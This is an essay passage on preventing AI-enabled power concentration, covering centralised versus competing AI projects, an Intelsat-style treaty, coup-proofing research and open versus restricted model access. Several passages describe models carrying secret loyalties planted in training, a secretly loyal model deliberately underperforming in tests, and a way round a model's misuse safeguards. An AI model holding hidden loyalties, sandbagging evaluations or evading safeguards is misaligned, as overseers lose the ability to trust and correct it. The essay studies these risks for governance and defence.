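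If there were several developers, each would still face some outside pressure. If one behaved badly, the others could refuse to deal with it, and customers with good AI of their own could demand evidence that its models had no secret loyalties. A coalition of many countries would be more legitimate than a single company or government, but would still face less outside pressure than competing developers would.

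None of this depends on the leader planning a coup, and it applies equally to a project that sincerely wants to make AI safe. However, the argument only covers a project that nobody else can match. A national project with a Chinese rival of similar strength would still feel pressure from abroad, although its own citizens might not benefit. Forethought also describes a case in which centralisation would spread power out, because separate companies would have carried the United States far enough ahead to dominate the world, while a slow and bureaucratic merger might let China keep up. Hadshar and Davidson give this little weight because it requires so many things to be true at once.

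### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer opposes public control of AI without assuming that superintelligence is coming. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, he treats AI as the latest of many communications technologies that politicians have wanted to run. He expects that under government ownership, officials would decide which companies and uses deserve support, replacing the market's trial and error. Companies would then compete for political favour, the United States would lose the private investment that put it ahead, and officials could influence what AI systems tell people.

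Thierer draws his evidence from ordinary politics. The Trump administration acquired stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies in about a year, and it used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer also cites Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the board that regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn found that the board protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only effective remedy was to abolish it.

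These cases are a problem for milder forms of public control too. Supporters of public shareholding argue that it would give citizens a say over AI companies. But the steel plant shows that a president can use a stake for political ends, such as deciding where a company makes steel, and the licence threats show how officials may use power over information. A government with a stake in an AI company might also try to decide how the company's chatbot describes the government.

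The R Street Institute essay is much weaker on private power. It contrasts a small group of regulators with thousands of entrepreneurs, but only a handful of companies can train frontier models. Competition did not stop Anthropic from deciding in 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public immediately, a case Thierer mentions. He would rely on broad taxes and general rules, and he counts licensing and lengthy reviews among the harms of nationalisation. Hadshar and Davidson would accept much heavier regulation, because they think a leading company could otherwise come to dominate everyone else. Both positions favour having several developers, but they conflict over proposals to inspect them.

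### How several companies could form an oligarchy

Keeping the companies separate may still leave a very small group in charge. Hadshar agreed with her 80,000 Hours interviewer that closely matched companies could leave intolerable power with a group of executives, and added that the group might include government officials. In one of her scenarios, elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to help choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

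Companies that compete for customers can still agree, without merging, on low taxes, weak oversight and friendly politicians. If a scandal at one company would bring regulation on all of them, each also has a reason to keep quiet about the others, and the scrutiny that Hadshar and Davidson expect from rivals would not happen. Such an understanding is easier to keep among fewer companies, so having two developers instead of six may reduce the risk of accidents but makes collusion more likely.

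Hadshar grants that a head of state could use personally loyal AI to seize power even when many equally capable companies sell to the government. In her account, this happens because democratic institutions have already weakened and the companies fail to oppose it together. A company that refuses on its own to supply such AI may lose the contract to a competitor.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave an idea of how this might go. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed every lawful use and labelled the company a security risk, and a $200 million contract collapsed. In August a judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply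 chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for the president and the Pentagon.

The dispute supports part of the case for separate companies. Anthropic could refuse, go to court and make its reasons public, all of which would have been harder for the managers of a government project. But the company lost its military business because it refused, and other suppliers will have seen that happen. An independent company is therefore only a weak check on a government that can punish it and buy from other companies.

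The government can also control who uses the best models without owning a developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. The stated reason was a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Even if the order was justified, one department decided who in the world could use these models, although several companies were competing to sell AI.

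Automation may weaken the companies' independence further. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that a company is hard to seize while it depends on its employees, and becomes easier to seize as machines replace them. A government that forces its way into AI development, perhaps because it fears a power grab by the company, could then become the new centre of power. If so, splitting development among separate companies will offer the least protection when AI is most powerful.

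These objections also put conflicting demands on the companies. To resist a head of state, they must all refuse to train personally loyal models, but to restrain one another, they must compete and expose each other's misconduct. Executives used to coordinating their refusals could use the same meetings to agree on many other things. A public rule would avoid some of this difficulty. Hadshar favours requiring governments to use *law-following AI*, AI trained to refuse orders that would break the law. If every supplier had to meet this requirement, a company could refuse a president's illegal request without first making a private deal with its competitors, and they could test its models against the same standard.

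## Central bodies with limited powers, and whether the limits would last

A middle position accepts central control over the riskiest part of AI development but tries to keep the central body too weak to dominate anyone. Its supporters hope to free safety work from the pressure of a race between companies without creating the all-powerful project that critics of centralisation fear. They would restrict what the body may do, divide control of it among several governments, or have inspectors monitor it. The founders would have to set these limits at the start, and the limits would have to bind the body even after it had the most powerful AI in the world.

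### A project that may only train models

Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought note against centralisation, has also sketched a single project with a deliberately narrow job. Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or carry out long tasks as an agent. Finally, companies add software to connect the model to tools, and they sell access to it.

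Davidson's project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. It could also do whatever post-training it needed for those two jobs, such as making AI agents to help with its research. It would have no right to do anything else, and inspectors would watch it closely. More than five private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, build products, sell access and check that each product was safe.

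The companies would all start from equally good models, so none could charge monopoly prices. The project could not spend monopoly profits on lobbying or use its AI to sway public opinion. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western developers would stop racing one another to pre-train bigger models, although the race with China could continue.

Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed to establish whether anyone could hold the project to these limits. The exemption for research agents is large, because AI that improves AI is the most valuable kind in an intelligence explosion, and the project would have the best of it in-house. A manager could also plant a secret loyalty during pre-training, and every company's products might inherit it. Several independent companies would at least have a chance to find it, provided that they received the weights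 and not just paid access. The companies could also keep racing on post-training, which has lately brought developers large gains, unless the rules capped that too.

### An international body modelled on Intelsat

The project's founders could give several governments votes in it instead of narrowing its job. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Hadshar, examines the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, as a precedent. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The Americans had the money and technology to build the network alone, but they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly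 that served only rich countries. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969.

Each country's votes depended on its use of the network, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

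Intelsat's members owned the system jointly. Each put in capital and paid for what it used, and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to inventions and technical data. Contracts went to members in proportion to their investment, but only if their prices and quality were competitive. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 US law, managed the system and hired other companies to engineer the satellites. Six of COMSAT's fifteen directors represented telecommunications carriers, six represented the general public, and the US president appointed the other three.

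These rules were explicitly temporary. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and let countries set up separate regional systems. So the leading country gave up control on schedule. But everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States was accepting less influence later in exchange for control early on. Forethought points out that the United States may refuse such a trade if its dominance in AI is growing. An intelligence explosion could produce that situation, so Intelsat is a much better precedent for setting up a shared project than for getting its strongest member to give up control.

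MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any AI model without the project's approval.

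The United States would get 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Two-thirds of the votes would be needed for major decisions, including choosing the developer, setting limits on the values it trains into the AI, releasing weights and amending the treaty. MacAskill's outline also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, although the draft treaty mentions only the votes.

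The rule that five other founders must consent to amendments could turn out to be essential. Another 23 per cent of the shares would be for sale to later members, including companies, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of these shares and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or just over two-thirds of the votes. Without the founders' rule, it could then amend the treaty alone. A safer treaty would fix the American share of the votes as well as of the equity.

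The design also relies on physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing, in which a chosen number of pieces reveal the secret and any smaller number reveal nothing. This would protect stored weights from any single government. To run the model, however, someone would normally have to bring the pieces together, and the founders would need to stop whoever ran the chips from making a copy. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

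Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought favours a time limit because people will be better at designing such an institution after more thought and with AI to help. It also favours fixed voting shares, because if votes rose with population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But a deadline does not determine what happens if the talks fail, and a member that likes the temporary rules has a reason to stall. Intelsat's permanent agreements came into force four years after negotiations opened, which would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

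MacAskill only tentatively thinks that such a project is feasible and desirable. He worries that it would be an unusual way to govern anything, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He also concedes that it would leave most of the world's people underrepresented. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, and now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because much of a monopoly's value is that it lets the developer slow down at the most dangerous moment. Forethought published the proposal as work in progress, and MacAskill does not currently plan to take it further.

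### Safeguards for a national project

A government that centralised AI without other countries would have to build the limits into its own institutions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) advises against centralising unless other risks make it necessary. For a government that does centralise, it recommends a partnership with private companies over nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the project's models. It also recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, ideally together with allied governments. Written rules would forbid anyone to use the AI for personal or party advantage, require the AI to follow the law, and make the project share its capabilities with several parties. The paper also recommends limiting how much any one official can decide alone.

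These rules would mean little if the project's leaders could secretly retrain its models. Different human teams should therefore control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and more than one person should review every piece of code. Staff should also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies of the fingerprint in several places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. It cannot reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training, so Forethought also wants auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history. To test the whole system, a separate team should try to plant loyalties and to obtain models that lack safeguards.

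Audits are especially hard in a single project because it has no rival developers to examine its models. Its own staff could audit the models, but the AI systems that helped them might have the same hidden loyalty as the model being audited.

### Who could remove the limits

Forethought admits that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. In its report on coups, it still expects them to reduce the risk substantially, partly because a leader could not remove some of them alone. A government that buys AI from a company cannot rewrite the terms of service by itself. Ending transparency or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful people, who might join forces to resist. And if a safeguard barely slows researchers down, a leader cannot plausibly use delays as a reason to scrap it.

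Forethought also expects many usurpers to be opportunists. An executive who would never plan a coup might still be tempted if he discovered that one instruction could make every future model loyal to him. If that instruction needed three other people's approval, he might never consider it. Forethought thinks such safeguards might prevent most attempts. This is a guess about motives, however, and the most determined plotters could still find a way round the safeguards.

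The report's most general reason for hope is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. The head of one AI company has to consider that the winner may be a rival or the president. Company heads and the president therefore all have some reason to agree now on rules that would bind whoever comes out ahead, and to hold one another to them later.

These arguments are stronger when several companies develop AI than when a central project does. A contract restrains a government because the company on the other side can refuse to change it, but a government that owns the developer is on both sides of the contract. Even a separate company may suffer heavily for refusing, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Uncertainty about who will win also ends once a central project exists, because everyone can see who runs it. The people in charge then have less reason to support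 rules that restrain them.

Critics of centralisation therefore reply that rules are easier to undo than competition. Rival companies have their own staff, chips, lawyers and customers, and a government that wants to get rid of them has to take them over openly. It can weaken a charter much more quietly, by leaving an inspector's post vacant or interpreting a clause more loosely. Competition can also end if one company pulls far ahead or a frightened government merges the competitors. But people are more likely to notice a merger than a vacant post, which gives them a chance to object.

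Rules also need an interpreter, who could end up with much of the power that the rules were supposed to limit. Suppose an AI system faces a case that its instructions don't cover. If it follows what the writers intended, they may have intended things that nobody else can find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. An army today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the country, but AI trained to defer completely would obey. If the AI judges for itself what the text reasonably means, someone may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to put enormous effort into testing both rules and models on odd cases before anyone relies on them.

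An international body would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Forethought, the board of the first AGI project would by default have the final say over what its AI was trained to do, including any change to the AI's constitution. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might be so far ahead that everyone else would regain power only if the project chose to return it. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Taiwan have strong leverage because nobody can currently replace the Dutch firm ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. That leverage weakens once the United States has enough chips to build AGI, so the other members would have to use it to secure the limits early.

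Anthropic's ownership rules are a current example of a limit that someone can change. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Before the company's flotation, the investment platform Webull reported a plan for the trustees, who are not ordinary shareholders, to elect a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The founders might also get shares with extra votes, which could give them more influence over major decisions and protect them from shareholders who want quick profits. Shares of this kind give Mark Zuckerberg about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta.

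Because the trust's power can be changed by amendment, its value as a check depends on who must agree to an amendment and how many votes the founders have. If the founders could get an amendment passed, the trust would protect the company from impatient investors but would restrain the founders only as long as they wanted it to.

### What rival armies do to coups

Governments have long had a similar problem with their armies, since an army strong enough to defend a government can also overthrow it. Many rulers respond with *counterbalancing*, which means keeping other armed forces, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias, outside the army's command. To study whether this prevents coups, the political scientist Erica De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De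 Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on security forces with sixteen case studies and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other armed forces. De Bruin found that giving some soldiers a reason to fight back matters more than making it harder for plotters to coordinate several forces. Members of a presidential guard resist because they expect a new regime to demote them or disband their unit. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to win. Matthews also found signs that capture is less likely when a separate guard protects the leader.

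Counterbalancing does not make coup attempts rarer, however. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force. De Bruin attributes this to officers' resentment of the new force. According to Hamilton College's summary, an earlier paper of hers found that counterbalancing "frequently backfires" by provoking coups. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a ruler who suspects a plot has good reason to create a new force. De Bruin's data cannot rule this out.

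The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. The Strategy Bridge reports a higher risk after rulers create militias or intelligence services, but no statistically significant change after they create presidential guards or militarised police. Coup attempts are also more likely to turn into civil war when the army has an armed rival. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but its coup attempt of 1965 became a civil war. A measure that makes coups fail more often can therefore still leave a country less safe.

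Counterbalancing is one part of what Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) calls coup-proofing, meaning everything a regime does to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan counted 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria and Iraq had been two of the most coup-prone countries in the world, but then became very stable. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in 1970 and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still ruling when Quinlivan wrote. They gave key posts to relatives and members of their own sect or tribe, kept a second army, and had several security agencies spy on the military and on one another. This made their armies worse at fighting wars, but neither man fell to a coup.

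Others doubt that coup-proofing removes the danger. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less frequent but that rulers' risk of eventually falling to one stayed high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best coup-proofing method depends on whether senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting. In an AI project, a safeguard against a rogue engineer might likewise do nothing to stop a rogue director.

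Syria and Iraq also show how coup-proofing can backfire even when it works, because it protects whoever is in power, including dictators. Similarly, if the leader of a central AI project were plotting to seize power, excellent security against other plotters could make it just as hard for voters and courts to intervene.

### Elected leaders who dismantle checks

Research on military coups offers little evidence about this last danger. De Bruin's book doesn't cover leaders who extend their own powers while in office, or countries whose norms against coups are as strong as America's. Yet an elected leader would be the most obvious person to misuse a government's AI project.

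In July 2021 Tunisia's elected president, the constitutional scholar Kais Saied, froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, then rewrote the constitution to expand the presidency's powers. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* describes this as one of many "self-coups" over the previous decade. In democracies, self-coups more often than not mark a turn towards autocracy. Surviving a coup can also give a leader an excuse to remove checks. De Bruin notes that after Turkey's failed 2016 coup, President Erdogan purged the army and the public service, arrested opponents and shut down media organisations.

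A leader may not need to break the rules to escape limits on their power. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, which allowed them to adopt a new constitution the following year without support from any other party. Supermajority rules like those in MacAskill's treaty have the same weakness, since they restrain a leader only while the leader lacks the required majority.

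AI could make this kind of takeover easier. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, for instance by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. A rule against partisan use of government AI would forbid this, but it would work only if someone independent of the leader noticed the pattern and had the power to stop it.

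### When AI replaces the soldiers

The number of people a ruler can trust has always limited how well coup-proofing works. In Syria, Asad relied on the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order in Northern Ireland during its conflict took about 20. Asad therefore could not have held down a country in revolt with young Alawite men alone, whereas a ruler with enough loyal robots would not need to win over anyone else.

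De Bruin's explanation for why rival forces work also depends on people. A guardsman resists a coup because he expects to lose his job, but an AI system has no career to protect. Two forces that run copies of the same model might even obey the same plotter. The practice of dividing force among several people who can refuse orders can still carry over to AI forces. Forethought suggests that junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act only on orders that several people had approved, and a court might veto unlawful orders. Each weapon should also have a remote off-switch that works whatever its AI has learned.

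The danger in the year after a new force appears may carry over too. Executives and generals who are about to lose control of AI systems might act before the new arrangement is ready, even though the systems themselves will not resent a rival. That is a reason to set up checks early, while these people have less to lose. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, a 2025 article on how dictators counterbalance, likewise starts from research showing that timing is essential to successful coup-proofing. Forethought wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can give real help to someone planning a coup.

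Rival forces would be hardest to keep separate if all their AI came from one source. Forethought recommends that an army buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough of them for a coup. This protection fails if the suppliers all use the same project's AI to design and pilot their weapons, so the AI would also have to come from several projects. A country with a single AI project could not meet that condition, and neither could one that adopted Davidson's plan, because every company would start from the same pre-trained model. Under MacAskill's treaty, allies would need the central project's permission to train frontier models that could serve as alternatives.

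## Sharing advanced AI widely or restricting it

Most checks on a leading AI project only work if people outside it also have capable AI. Auditors with much weaker tools may miss a model's secret loyalty, and an army can't buy from several suppliers if only one project makes good models. Some people therefore want as many people as possible to have access to the best AI, so that nobody gets far ahead. Others argue that some models are too dangerous for general use because they could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Many people accept part of each position. 80,000 Hours, for example, suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe and with several trusted bodies when it isn't. This suggestion doesn't settle how often wide sharing is safe or who decides whether it is.

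### Open weights and cheap access

A developer can share a model by selling access over the internet. The weights stay on its own computers, so the developer can block requests, keep records and close accounts. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this *open-weight* model, retrain it or sell access to it, and the developer cannot take it back.

For people worried about concentrated power, this permanence is an advantage. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026, the company shut off access to both. According to Masnick and Gellis in *mythos*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, the tip that led to the controls came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. According to a later notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a set of American organisations regained access to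 one of the models, Mythos 5, with the government's approval. Nobody could have withdrawn a published model this way, so an opposition party or a foreign ministry that ran its own copy would have kept it.

Open weights also make a model easier to inspect. Researchers can study its internal workings and confirm that they are running the same version they tested earlier, while customers who buy online access can't. But researchers could still miss a well-hidden loyalty, because the weights don't include the training data or code.

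Published models also lower prices. Several companies can sell access to the same model, so its price falls towards the cost of running it. Developers of closed models can then charge more than that only for what their models do better, which leaves them less profit to spend on lobbying.

The broader argument for wide access is that seizing power depends more on having an advantage over others than on capability itself. Forethought argues that if everyone had the AI capabilities that help with a coup, a small group would still struggle to take over a country because others could keep it in check. If a president used AI to find legal loopholes for weakening the courts, opponents could use AI to find the same loopholes and warn people about them.

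Sharing AI widely works only if the shared models are close to the best. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a delay of that length would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. Publishing last year's model would then do little to reduce the leader's advantage.

### Who owns the computers

In its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme technological risks, considers open source an "insufficient" remedy. It points out that the leading technology companies became very powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. Openness also often helps those with the most resources, and it may make some companies less dependent on others without giving the general public more power. The institute offered up to $4 million in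 grants but warned that it would probably reject projects that treated wide availability as the whole of "democratization".

People who have a model's weights still need computing power to run it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI system, if it were as computationally efficient as a human brain. A company could use those copies as a workforce, while a citizen with the same weights and one good computer might run only a handful. Some models also give better answers when they get more computing time, so a rich user can get more out of even a single copy.

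Publishing weights can therefore take power from AI developers while leaving the owners of chips and data centres as powerful as before. It could even make those owners more powerful, because free models increase demand for computers to run them.

One answer is to build more data centres in other democracies. 80,000 Hours lists this as a possible measure, and Longview Philanthropy has offered to fund research on it. Longview wants allied democracies to share the computing power behind advanced AI, so that no single country holds it all, and to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals as a group. A country such as Germany or Japan with plenty of its own data centres could keep public services running if the US government cut off access to an American model. It could also test American models thoroughly before its army or civil service relied on them.

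Data centres alone would not make a country independent, however. An American company might own them, and American authorities could then pressure that company. New chips would still come mostly from Nvidia and TSMC. A country with no frontier developer would also need access to someone else's model weights, so this remedy works much better alongside open models.

Building data centres abroad can also backfire. It spreads power between countries but not within them, and it could give a prime minister who wants to rule alone a large AI workforce that nobody in the country had before. If developers keep copies of their weights at more sites, spies also have more places to steal them from. Longview's two aims may conflict, because the quickest way to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals could be to build wherever electricity, money and expertise are easiest to find, which might often be the United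 States.

### What attackers do with available models

People who want to restrict AI can point to attacks that are already happening. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for defence against hacking, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about defending against software that directs AI agents to look for and exploit weaknesses. Such software was originally meant for security teams to test their own organisation's systems by attacking them.

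*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, attacks had become cheaper largely because this software was widely available and attackers could combine it with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

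Open models help attackers, but keeping all weights secret would not have stopped every attack, because some attackers could buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. It is also unclear from the NCSC's finding how much of the rise is due to open weights and how much to the hacking software. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was easy to detect. The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For hacking at this level, better security looks like a more useful response than a ban on open models, which people could keep using anyway.

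More capable models could change that. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had not planted a flaw in the test for them to find. November's reassurance may not hold if open models reach the same level before organisations improve their defences.

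Defenders can use these abilities too. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project that maintains Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

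### Biological weapons

The argument for restriction is stronger in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, a single malicious user among millions could cause a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours treats this risk as a major reason for concern about misuse.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often remove these safeguards with a little further training. The Future of Life Institute gave the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, a grant to solicit work on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. If the work succeeds, developers could publish more models without helping would-be bioterrorists. Until then, anyone who publishes a model has to assume that some users will run it without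 safeguards.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. This is good evidence against the fear that those models could quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Practical skill matters in biology, and a model that does well in a written exam may not be able to teach it.

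But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and experienced biologists might gain more from AI than novices do. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Once a model's weights are published, people can keep retraining it and connecting it to better tools, so a test on the day of release can underestimate what the model will eventually help someone do.

### How restriction creates exclusive access

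Restricting AI can also concentrate power, because somebody always keeps access. Forethought expects developers to withhold their most powerful hacking and military research capabilities for safety reasons, and to release less dangerous ones only after a delay. These delays may get longer as AI becomes more dangerous. With only a few leading developers, this could leave one or two projects with much better AI than anyone else for a long time.

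Access could then narrow further inside each project. When Forethought wrote its report in 2025, many employees could use versions of new models that had few safeguards. A company that took security seriously would withdraw this access as the models became more dangerous, and most employees would no longer need it once AI had automated research. But a chief executive could demand full, unmonitored access in order to work faster, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Both leaders would be hard to refuse, and they could also direct more computing power to their own projects.

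Each of these steps has a sensible justification, so the result can come about without anyone planning it, and outsiders might not notice. A model secretly loyal to one person or group could deliberately do badly in tests, and everyone else would underestimate its abilities.

In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a government centralises AI development and lets only a few senior officials, including the president, use its best hacking capabilities. Meanwhile, the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The restriction was meant to keep hacking tools away from criminals and foreign enemies, but it also kept them from people who might have found and fixed the security flaws in the robots' software before he could use them.

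### Who should have access to what

Forethought's coup report compares how the risks of a coup and of proliferation change as more people can use a dangerous capability. If the model refuses everyone, both risks are low as long as the safeguards hold. But if one person gets around them, that person alone has the capability. Forethought most wants to avoid this situation because it makes the risk of a coup very high. Sharing the capability with several trusted parties lets them check one another while still keeping it from terrorists and hostile states. Giving it to everyone does the most to prevent exclusive access, but also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it.

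The first few trusted organisations given access probably matter most, because they can check one another. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting in a hostile user. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5 per cent with five organisations, 40 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. One more organisation may be a valuable check when only four others have access, but it adds little except risk when 199 others do. For the most dangerous capabilities, a handful of holders would therefore be better than hundreds, provided that they were really independent, since five agencies that all answer to the president would do little to stop the president.

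The right number of holders depends on the capability, and Forethought gives separate advice for four kinds.

It would not share *military* capabilities widely. Several government bodies should oversee the research, and companies should not develop weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises the work. A factory that makes ordinary robots would need similar oversight if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch to making armed ones.

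*Hacking* capabilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the army, and to others later. But repairing a security hole and exploiting it both start with finding it. Forethought therefore wants several parties to monitor this work, so that nobody can report some holes and secretly keep others to exploit later. These parties would also need good reason to believe that the AI could not hack the monitoring system.

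For *AI research*, the report recommends giving access to employees in several teams, outside auditors and government testing institutes. Otherwise a few executives might give models secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. Banning suspicious tasks would not work well, because researchers who study hidden objectives have good reasons to build models with them. Instead, the AI could do such work but log it, so that reviewers could later compare the logs with each person's duties. Or it could require several people's approval first, with stricter rules for projects that use a lot of computing power. No team should have far more computing power for AI research than the others, even if all the teams use the same model.

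*Strategy* includes political campaigning, persuasion, forecasting and general office work like that done by lawyers or civil servants. Forethought would make these capabilities public wherever possible, because most are useful to society and releasing them seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while someone with sole access might win elections by huge margins or outmanoeuvre every opponent. If a capability has to stay private, trusted outsiders should have the same access as the head of state and the AI company's executives, which could also help legislators and journalists follow events. If that is impossible, those outsiders should at least be able to monitor how others use it.

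This advice would be difficult to carry out because one model usually has several of these abilities. A company cannot publish the weights of a model that excels at political strategy and withhold the same model's hacking ability. Selling access online gives the company more control. Masnick and Gellis describe how Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, which passed a request to an older model if they detected likely misuse. This approach is only as safe as the software that separates the capabilities, and a way round the safeguards soon led to the June export controls.

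### Project Glasswing

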